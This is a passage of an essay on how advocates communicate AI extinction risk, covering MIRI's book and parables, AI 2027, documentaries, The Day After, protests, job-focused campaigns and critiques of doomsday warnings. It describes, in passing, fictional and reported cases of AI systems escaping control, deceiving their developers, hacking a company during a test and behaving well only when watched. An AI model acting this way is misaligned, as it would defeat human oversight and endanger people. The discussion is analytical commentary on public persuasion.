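
Yudkowsky and Soares often make such points with parables. To show how intelligence beats strength, they imagine gods competing to design species. One god designs an ape with a big brain and no claws or armour, and the others see little promise in it. Another parable shows that a mind can be very capable and still want something that seems pointless to us. Its intelligent birds care intensely that the number of stones in a nest should be prime, and find it hard to imagine a clever creature that wouldn't. A reader who has never trained an AI system can follow both parables. MIRI shared praise online that called the parables "very well told".

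But a parable's author decides how it ends. The birds make it easier to believe that an alien mind *could* have strange goals, but the reader still needs a reason to think that training will produce such a mind. The book offers a comparison with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. This comparison is an argument, and sceptics can answer that developers, unlike evolution, choose what to reward and can check the results as they go.

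The middle of the book tells a single extinction story. A company gives a new system called Sable enormous computing power to work on mathematical problems. Sable escapes its makers' control, earns money, recruits human helpers and eventually spreads an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and in the end everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would go this way. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, in which an amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him.

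The story is mainly for readers who accept that a superintelligence might be hostile but cannot see how software could hurt them. It probably also makes the danger feel more likely, just as naming terrorism made flight insurance seem worth more. Yet each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. A reader who finds the disease in the story far-fetched may also reject the general claim, even though that claim doesn't depend on the disease.

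The book closes by proposing an international halt. The authors insist that the situation is "not hopeless", which is consistent with Witte's model for a threat this large. The halt offers readers a remedy that might work, but not much that they can do themselves.

### Who reads a long argument

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors have drawn millions of views. Yudkowsky's earlier article in *TIME* was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week in 2023, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Reviewers of the book were divided. According to the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari wrote in the *Guardian* that it was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". In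 *Book review*, Williams (2026), who had been reading widely about AI but did not have this book on his list, called its title hyperbolic, which is the reading the authors had tried to rule out.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the book might turn some people off, but that somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. Other people who worry about AI could not honestly write such a book. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it ahead of better-connected groups, and getting the answer "moral clarity". But he says that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. If they all took Soares's advice and said what they believed, the public would hear a lot of uncertainty. MIRI's reasons for candour are reasons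 for people to state their real level of confidence, so they support a message of near-certain death only from someone who is nearly certain.

The larger worry is that long arguments reach only people who enjoy them. Trippenbach and colleagues think logical cases for extinction risk have failed to catch on because most people take their opinions from friends and respected figures in their communities. They note that people in AI safety are a poor guide to everyone else, since an early warning of mortal danger drew many of them to the field.

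MIRI replies that most people don't have to read the book. Its strategy describes a cycle in which people first hear about the danger on a talk show or social media, then look up a book or website, and afterwards follow the news. MIRI considers technical readers disproportionately important because they are the most likely to convince others and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win back. It also thinks people are more receptive when they hear about the problem from sources they already trust. Late in 2025, it planned to make less new material and help other people use what it had. In 2026 it started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that this wider coverage should draw in readers who have never thought about extinction.

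This is a sensible answer about reach, but the argument may be lost as people pass the message on. Someone who tells her brother that AI is going to kill everyone has given him the conclusion without the reasoning. He may become concerned, but he is no better able to tell a useful law from a useless one. MIRI has little data on how often this happens. It admitted in its 2024 strategy that the effect of different channels is hard to measure, and in December 2025 it was still hoping to hire someone to find out which arguments were working.

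### Making the danger visible

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, on the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017). It opens like a product launch, with a chief executive showing off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a dummy's head. Invented news reports follow, in which unknown attackers use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. Russell then appears as himself, explains that the film combines existing technologies, and calls for action while there is still time. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva, and it spread quickly online.

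The film is about people using machines to kill people, so it supports none of the five steps of the extinction argument. Communicators remember it for showing an unfamiliar danger in settings that viewers recognise from the evening news. It was also specific enough for critics to test. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and that nobody would find a defence, and Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal.

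*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, does something similar for loss of control. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. When the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on and AI eventually wipes out humanity, and in the other it slows down and people stay in control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published forecasts so that readers could check the assumptions behind the plot. The dated events make an AI takeover easier to fear, mainly by giving readers a sense of when it might happen. They also make the scenario easy for opponents to attack if the dates pass without the predicted events.

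The scenario's best-known reader is J.D. Vance. Soon after he read it, an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares reports that some of his friends thought this a bad sign, but Soares himself was pleased that Vance was engaging with the real problem. It's impossible to know how much *AI 2027* influenced the answer, but a story about an AI race may leave a politician more afraid of losing the race than of the AI itself.

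By 2026 video makers were presenting the argument visually. The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the Sable story. Its web page for the video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, also links to several critiques of the book, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The animation channel Rational Animations adapted the book's chapter on why the technical problem is so hard. Foregone Films released *Seat at the Table*, a 16-minute drama about superintelligence.

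The most ambitious attempt is Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers, says that nuclear war has one obvious worst case to show an audience, but AI touches so much that "you could make a million movies". The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera and built the film around Roher, who was expecting his first child. In the film, he learns that AI might cause human extinction and tells his wife, who sends him to find hope. He meets the optimists, and finally three heads of AI companies, who fail to reassure him.

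The radio segment *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence* (Inskeep, 2026) includes a scene in which Roher asks his interviewees whether they want children. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety says, "Let's get through this critical period". Yudkowsky says that he would "in some other world than this world". A viewer can understand a person who puts off having a family, even if that viewer could not follow a lecture on training methods.

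MIRI (2026) ranked the film alongside its own book and urged supporters to fill cinemas on the opening weekend. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run, though MIRI later acknowledged that it had not reached "a critical mass". Some academics disliked the effect it might have on viewers. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a screening after which a panel agreed that the film amplified hype and anxiety, which help AI companies attract investment and contracts. One panellist spoke of a widespread feeling that AI has fallen out of the sky and nobody can do anything about it. The producer Jonathan Wang says the team wanted viewers to feel that the present course is not inevitable, but it would take a survey to find out whether they did.

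### *The Day After*

People who make such films often mention *The Day After* when they explain what they hope for. It is a television drama about a nuclear attack that devastates a town in Kansas. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who appear in *The AI Doc*, have said for years that the world needs a film like it for AI. ABC broadcast the drama on 20 November 1983. According to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), 62 percent of people watching television at that hour saw it, or about 100 million people. That is 1,250 times the number of tickets *The AI Doc* sold in its first ten days.

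David Craig, a television producer, told GBH's *Forty years after 'The Day After'* (2023) that a drama could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race. His book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Harris and Raskin put more weight on the film's effect on President Reagan. They recall that it left him "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent nuclear war, and that he signed a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals four years later. Harris adds that the film was not a "magic bullet".

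Reagan's diary is more ambiguous than their retelling. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes him resolving to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" as well as to prevent nuclear war. Raskin leaves the deterrent out. Reagan was building up America's nuclear forces, so he could have been horrified by the film and still taken it as support for the buildup. He also wrote that he couldn't say whether the film would help the anti-nuclear movement.

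*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) provides better evidence about ordinary viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial changes in people's feelings and plans. Reports of opinion polls had suggested that the film changed little, but those polls had concentrated on government policy. Respondents reacted to the idea of nuclear war with more passive emotions. They thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less eager to. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

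This is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, which would predict less willingness to act. Steyaert (1985) had predicted the same, reasoning that the film would frighten viewers without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Perhaps people resolved to act because they felt worse, and would have dropped the idea once it took up an evening. Intentions reported in a survey are weak evidence of whether they would have followed through.

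Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity and controversy around the film were part of its effect. Other news may also have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany. If controversy caused much of the change, a film about AI needs a national argument around it more than a perfect script, and a documentary with 80,000 ticket buyers is unlikely to start one.

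Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the precedent carries over at all. They count *The Day After* among the films that did mobilize the public, but point out that its audience already knew what it was about. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the photographs, and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. People have no comparable memory to help them imagine an AI takeover.

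### The trouble with looking like a film

People's pictures of an AI takeover come from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that heroes and killer robots lead audiences to group the whole subject with supervillain stories. They also expect *AI 2027* to feel unrealistic to anyone without an intuition for exponential growth. On this view, a vivid story raises emotion but lowers credibility.

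The obvious reply is to avoid Hollywood's conventions. *Slaughterbots* has no machine with a will of its own, *AI 2027* is largely about office politics and computing budgets, and *The AI Doc* uses real people. Soares (2026) also answers the complaint directly in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, arguing that this is not a science-fiction story and that the world should act on the warning signs.

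The complaint may also be less common than communicators fear. When people told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the statement on extinction risk, few mentioned science fiction, though more may have been thinking of it.

A small comparison slightly favours stories. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts each (25 people per text) and asked whether it had changed how concerned they were about catastrophic risks. He scored the answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

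| Text | Average change in concern | Much more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A story about gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 36% |
| What experts think | 1.52 | 24% |
| An analogy for superintelligence | 1.36 | 8% |
| Why AI may pursue goals literally and seek power | 1.24 | 16% |

The story came first and the text closest to MIRI's core argument came last. But the gap between them in the final column is five people (nine against four), and differences this large would arise by chance fairly often even if all four texts worked equally well (p = 0.18). Wilson also recruited a fifth of his readers from friends and family, and asked people to judge their own change, which encourages agreeable answers. The result is a reason to run a larger test, and some evidence against the idea that fiction about AI leaves people indifferent.

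### Protest as a picture

A protester can make the danger visible without fiction by acting as though it were real. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted the head of DeepMind to say the company would stop developing more powerful AI if other companies did the same. Marchers in San Francisco took a similar demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026.

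A 1968 experiment helps explain the appeal of this. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them carried on writing. People decide whether something is an emergency partly by looking at one another, and almost everyone a voter meets is carrying on as normal. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes to change that with a group called Firebell, a "giant human fire-alarm for AI". Members would endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and then make noise about it, such as by ringing bells across a city at eight every evening.

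A resignation can send the same signal. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic because he feared extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days. They also credit the company heads who were calling for a slowdown that week, so the surge cannot be attributed to his resignation alone.

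Protests are easier to dismiss than the smoke in the experiment, which was alarming by itself. The subjects only needed permission to take it seriously. Someone who passes a hunger striker sees a very worried man and may conclude that something is wrong with him. A large crowd is harder to dismiss, but people who expect a small one have little reason to turn up. MIRI now asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too. This addresses the problem of efficacy, since nobody has to march unless the crowd will be big enough to matter. It is also a change from 2024, when MIRI decided to leave protests to other groups.

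MIRI moved further toward the second view in November 2026 with *Do not accept*, a campaign film and website made with the agency Don't Panic. The site lists seven terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. The first is that their systems are already escaping control, which the site illustrates with an August news report about hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In 2023, a campaigner would have needed an invented story to illustrate that point. The framing appeals not only to fear but also to the resentment that Sandman associates with risks people never chose.

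In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter rcc (2026), who shares MIRI's concern, thought the film would convince few newcomers. rcc approves of emotional appeals but objects that this one makes viewers feel bad about human extinction, which they already opposed, and then asks them to stop superintelligence without explaining how it would lead to extinction. Another commenter, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. They may both be right about different viewers. The schoolteacher who gave a 10 percent estimate already connects superintelligence with extinction, and the film could make her worry in a way she hadn't when she gave her estimate. But it would give the economist who trusts developers to fix dangerous systems no argument to answer.

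## Two views that hold the worst danger back: familiar harms first, or measured warnings

MIRI's book and campaign film both put the end of humanity first. Many people who want stricter rules for AI think this is the wrong place to begin. Some would start with harms voters already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Others want calmer warnings, either because a failed prediction would discredit the next one or because they think the danger is mostly imaginary.

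### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians listen mainly to organized interests, and the AI industry is well organized. Political funds are already working to elect legislators who won't regulate the industry, much as the cryptocurrency industry's funds did. They believe only public pressure can outweigh this influence, so they judge a message by whether it gets people to act.

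By that standard, they think the extinction message fails for three reasons. One is that it reminds people of death. According to terror management theory in psychology, such reminders make people cling to the beliefs they already hold and avoid thinking about the subject. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then get people's attention but soon lose it.

Another is exponential growth. In an old story, a man asks a maharajah for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The request sounds modest, but the last square alone needs about nine quintillion grains (2^63). Most people, even educated people who know about this bias, guess far too low. AI that helps to build better AI might improve in a similar way, so the case for acting early depends on a kind of growth that people misjudge.

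Finally, people engage with information more readily, and remember it better, when they can connect it to their own lives. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. Most people have had a job and many have children, so they can relate to harms involving work or children more easily than to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. A schoolteacher who seldom thinks about extinction still sees her pupils using chatbots every day.

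The best evidence for this approach also counts against part of the theory behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose along with searches about AI and suicide after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. A child's suicide is about as strong a reminder of death as a news story can be, yet people searched for more information. Perhaps they were willing to because the death was someone else's, or because parents could imagine preventing it. Either way, the lack of a personal connection seems to explain the public's indifference to extinction better than a general dislike of thinking about death does. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they are applying findings from other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI.

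Job warnings also have a weakness. In a test by the same researchers, messages about jobs ranked first and messages about extinction ranked last, but people in their focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain, which gave them, in Witte's terms, a way to control the danger without political action.

By 2026, campaigners were putting the approach into practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. It also reported that safety advocates were now turning to social media videos and popular anger at AI companies. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns against extinction risk, defends the change, saying that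 campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination" and that those who refuse are stuck.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First goes further. He told Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms, and that the disease is a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. If he is right, a campaign about jobs also addresses a cause of extinction risk, because the same lack of control over companies makes both job losses and extinction more likely. But this covers only part of the extinction argument, since a company fully accountable to the public could still build a system whose goals it had failed to check.

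### Does this hide the real worry?

When a campaigner fears extinction but talks about chatbots because of poll results, the parents who sign her petition have not agreed to anything about superintelligence, and they may feel used when they find out what the campaign was for. Some people in AI safety also think the disguise is unnecessary, since polls show that many voters will listen to the real argument. Soares's complaint about SB 1047, that listeners grow suspicious when a speaker's requests don't match their stated fears, applies here too.

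Opponents have already noticed the strategy of leading with familiar harms. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the open letter from DeepLearning.AI, predicts a flood of messages about whatever tests well, including warfare and the environment. Its writer checks whether critics of AI hold a consistent position or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". One of the letter's examples is data centres, whose environmental effects it considers much less serious than the public fears. If that is true, a campaigner who repeats those fears will be less believable when she later warns of extinction.

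The policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks this suspicion could also lose votes. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he recalls that 99 American senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was spontaneous. If safety groups had organized that opposition beforehand, the ban's supporters could have called it fake, and in future they might say the same about people who object without being organized.

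Those who favour starting with familiar harms reply that choosing a subject is different from lying about it. Children and workers are suffering real harm, and a person can care about both them and extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues publish their aim of reducing catastrophic risk and want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs wider rules.

A campaign can also mention both dangers. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, has a web page that begins with the jobs AI may take and then tells readers that "job loss is only the tip of the iceberg". In February 2026, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* announced a joint protest by PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with current harms. The groups kept separate sign-up pages, and PauseAI made its own demands about slowing development, so people who marched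 with Pull the Plug knew what they were marching for.

The objection is therefore strong against a campaigner who conceals her main worry but weak against one who waits until the second paragraph to state it. The open campaigner still faces the original difficulties of writing about extinction when she turns to it from jobs, and she must hope that her readers are by then interested enough to continue.

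### Would the rules help?

Even an honest campaign about jobs might produce laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could do better. They expect pressure from parents, workers and other groups to add up to "policy demand", and they think politicians who want to satisfy all these groups may pass broader rules than any one group asked for. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment", though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

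Much depends on what the laws contain. The table below gives rough judgements about five laws that voters might demand. Trippenbach and colleagues favour laws like the last three.

| Law | Effect on the familiar harm | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Fewer children use them | Almost none |
| Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI | Makes losing a job less costly | Almost none |
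| Liability for injuries | Gives companies a reason to prevent them | Some, though nobody can sue after an extinction |
| Independent testing before release | Testers may catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Possibly large if the tests cover loss of control, but little for systems that a company uses only internally |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report hidden defects | Possibly large, since staff see internal systems first |

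The laws that are easiest to explain to an angry parent tend to be near the top. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall there, and that parental controls or content warnings might satisfy the public without making governments any better able to check what companies build. They think campaigners can avoid this by treating each new law as a first step.

Leicht doubts that campaigners could steer a popular movement so precisely. The most useful rules keep changing as the technology does, and a movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the data supports it, but there is no such count for extinction risk, so supporters have little way to tell a useful change of plan from a betrayal. Easier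 causes, such as hostility to big companies, would gradually take over, and politicians could satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about extinction.

McCoy answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape them. He told Transformer that if the AI safety community stays away, "its concerns will be left out".

The hopeful side has a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a law that covers far more than such material, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But the extensions still dealt with recognisable harms to individuals, such as faked intimate images of real people. Going from such harms to systems that escape their makers' control would be a much bigger step.

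Leicht would prefer several narrow organizations, each speaking for people with a specific interest. His example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. This largely answers the honesty objection, because such a group does care most about the cause it names. But none of these groups exists to argue for rules aimed at preventing extinction, so it is unclear who would.

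### Crying wolf

Some people who fear extinction want quieter warnings because they worry about what happens if a predicted date passes without disaster. Suppose voters hear in 2026 that AI may kill everyone by 2030. If they are alive in 2031 and using AI for everyday tasks, the scientists and politicians who spoke up will look foolish, perhaps just as the systems are becoming dangerous.

Writers on AI safety strategy forums advise speakers to stress that nobody knows when the worst danger might arrive, and to describe the laws they want as precautions against a possibility. Critics tend to treat any call for regulation as a prediction. OpenAI delayed releasing its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as misinformation, and people now cite the delay as a failed doomsday warning.

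*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) shows how easily an old warning can discredit a new one. Serazio describes a rogue AI model and experts demanding a moratorium, then reveals that he is talking about March 2023. The open letter of that month asked for a pause and warned of "profound risks", but it gave no date for a catastrophe, so it has not yet been proved wrong. Readers may still feel they have heard all this before.

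The usual defence of such warnings is a fable, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. A boy shouts that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf, and the villagers run out and find nothing. The next time, only some of them come. The third time, nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The boy had claimed only a 5 percent chance, and a warning like that should be a false alarm 19 times out of 20.

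Suppose he gives twenty such warnings, each accurate and independent of the rest. The chance that all of them pass without a wolf is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so more than one in three perfectly accurate boys would have nothing to show for twenty warnings. It would take 59 quiet warnings in a row to bring the chance below 5 percent.

Quiet nights are still evidence against the boy's estimates. Suppose a villager at first thinks it equally likely that his estimates are right and that the area has no wolves. After two quiet nights, she should put the chance that he is right at 47 percent (0.95² ÷ (1 + 0.95²)). After twenty, she should put it at 26 percent. So the villagers in the fable gave up on him much too soon, but those who trust him a little less after each quiet night are reasoning correctly.

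Whether she should still get out of bed for the twenty-first warning depends on how much harm a wolf would do her. At 26 percent trust, the warning means a 1.3 percent chance of a wolf (0.26 × 0.05). If losing her flock is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip, the trip is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 percent, so she should still go. A neighbour with a few old sheep, for whom a wolf is only ten times as bad as the trip, needs a 10 percent chance and shouldn't have gone even for the first warning. Extinction would kill everyone, but people also disagree about how bad a false alarm would be. Someone waiting for AI to help find a cure for her illness would lose more from a needless pause than someone who dislikes chatbots.

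A reader of the fable objected that people learn to ignore oversensitive car alarms, and would likewise learn to ignore a boy who shouts whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 5 percent. The reader also pointed out that the debate over AI resembles a village with many boys, who give very different odds and mostly do not claim that the wolf is here now. A listener who cannot tell them apart may blame the careful boy for the careless one's mistakes. It would take experiments to show how people actually judge a forecaster whose warning does not come true.

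Most extinction warnings rest on the same few claims about how AI will behave, so they are not independent. If each of twenty warnings had a 5 percent chance of coming true, the chance that none did would be 36 percent if they were independent, but 95 percent if they were all right or all wrong together. The absence of a disaster would then be even weaker evidence against the warnings. Nobody would be left to record an extinction warning that came true, so any list of past ones can contain only misses. A fairer test would score the same people's predictions about nearer events, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year.

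The fable protects only people who gave low odds. If someone put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 90 percent and humanity is still here in 2031, the forecast will be hard to defend, because it gave humanity only a one in ten chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares are less open to this criticism than they sound, since they predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, without giving a year.

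Some participants in the forum debate think that stressing uncertainty is the greater danger. In their experience, many people will accept a 10 percent chance of extinction in return for what AI might bring, but few will accept 90 percent. They also think that overconfidence damages a speaker's credibility mainly with technical experts, while voters and politicians expect plain statements. These are reasons for people who put the chance at 90 percent to say so, but they don't justify people who put it at 10 percent sounding more certain than they are.

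Careful wording may get lost in news coverage anyway. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He later told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a leading critic of the AI industry's claims, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI is not going to kill everyone by 2030. His headline denies a stronger claim than Coxon made, and readers in 2031 are more likely to remember the headline than Coxon's exact words.

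The possibility of violence is another reason, besides trust, to be careful. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction risk and, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case cannot show that warnings cause violence. Transformer points out that if they did, one might expect decades of grave warnings about the climate to have led to attacks on oil executives, and they have not.

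### The charge that warnings are advertising

Another group of critics doesn't see the public's calm as a problem. They think the schoolteacher's 10 percent estimate is wrong, and that a campaign that made her worry would mislead her further. Some add that the AI companies want her to believe the estimate.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn that AI could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He says the fantasy distracts from damage that AI is already doing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story the industry has imposed. This criticism dates back at least to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatories the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described as essentially shouting "hold me back!",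 according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, is more careful and accepts that the risks may be real. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" whatever the speaker intends. AI companies have spent enormous sums and are preparing to sell shares to the public, so they need investors to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio suggests that describing a machine as able to end civilization also implies that it can handle routine work such as email.

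This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, so proof that the warnings are sincere cannot answer it. It does need evidence that warnings attract money or customers, and some of Serazio's own material suggests otherwise. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people to start businesses. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes a book club and writes a child's fan letter. Companies evidently don't advertise AI to customers by warning of extinction, though they may tell investors something different.

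It also matters which part of the extinction argument people hear, because a warning about AI's power alone is much more useful for selling AI than a warning about control. The first step of the argument, that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything, is excellent advertising. The second step, that its makers cannot reliably check what it is aiming at, describes a defect. Someone who wants help with her emails has no use for a system that may pursue goals of its own.

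Businesses have used fear before, usually against a competitor. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* similarly accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free open-source systems that compete with theirs. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) likewise argues that the industry leaders who signed the statement on extinction have proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. This charge is more plausible than the claim that fear sells chatbots, since an established company can gain from a rule that is expensive for newcomers to follow. It gives the public a reason to examine who would benefit from a proposed law, but it does not make the danger less likely.

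People who warn about extinction answer that most of them have nothing to sell. In TIME, several academics who helped organize the 2023 statement pointed out that most of the signatories did not work for industry. The same was partly true in September 2026. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Coxon had given up his job. These replies answer Seymour's charge well, because it is about what insiders mean. They answer Serazio less well, who could say that an independent professor makes a more convincing advertisement than a chief executive.

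### The charge that the argument is weak

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, sets motives aside for the most part and asks what the risk consists of. He uses the formula

R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it and V is how vulnerable that thing is. Here the exposure is every human life from some point on. But the hazard, he argues, is seldom AI. If AI helps someone to design a supervirus, the hazard is the virus, and if AI sets off nuclear weapons, the hazard is the weapons. He finds it odd that such stories make people anxious about AI instead of about disarmament or research on epidemics. If a supervirus is possible, someone may invent it a little later without AI, so the world needs defences that work whoever makes it.

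Better defences would be worth having in any case. But the formula does not show that AI is the wrong thing to worry about, because AI can change H. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a virus this decade is 1 percent without AI and 4 percent with it. AI then accounts for three of the four percentage points, even though the hazard is a virus in both cases. Halving the world's vulnerability would reduce the total risk as much as cutting the chance from 4 percent to 2, while removing AI's contribution would cut the chance to 1 percent.

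Benthall recognises that some people instead mean that AI itself is the hazard. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall asks how vulnerable people would be in that case. He wants researchers to study how groups have resisted domination in the past, whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and parts that AI needs, and who would pay its running costs while it took over. He thinks these are questions for social scientists, and that people who test language models have no special ability to answer them. He supports regulating AI and admits that he may benefit from the fear he criticises.

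Those who warn would say that Benthall, in listing defences, assumes we know where the attack will come from. A system better than people at planning could look for whatever they had left unguarded. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with their comparison to a chess program. Still, anyone worried about extinction should want answers to Benthall's questions about power and parts.

Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He defends Coxon against false claims about his career and politics, and values his account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he separates what Coxon had seen at work from his speculation outside his expertise, and complains that the media rarely do. Cooper could take Coxon's word that many colleagues feared extinction, but would still need to ask whether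 they were right.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because it depends on dubious assumptions about intelligence and society and would have to overcome many physical limits. The essay grants that the subject draws attention to AI safety, but warns that using something so emotive could backfire. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes similar claims by the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It denies that progress has strict speed limits, and that anyone can set aside a class of "speculative" risks to deal with later. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Popular Science in 2023, rejected the choice between present and future harms. He thought it as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them.

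The two sides could still support some of the same laws. The Noema critics believe that researchers can reduce even the extreme risks by working on tangible problems, without anyone declaring extinction a global priority. Independent testing would suit both these critics and Trippenbach and colleagues. The two sides would probably disagree once a powerful new system passed its tests. The critics could take the result as good news, but anyone who accepts the third step of the extinction argument would have to ask whether the system had behaved well because people were watching.

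## Whether arguments change belief, and whether concern follows

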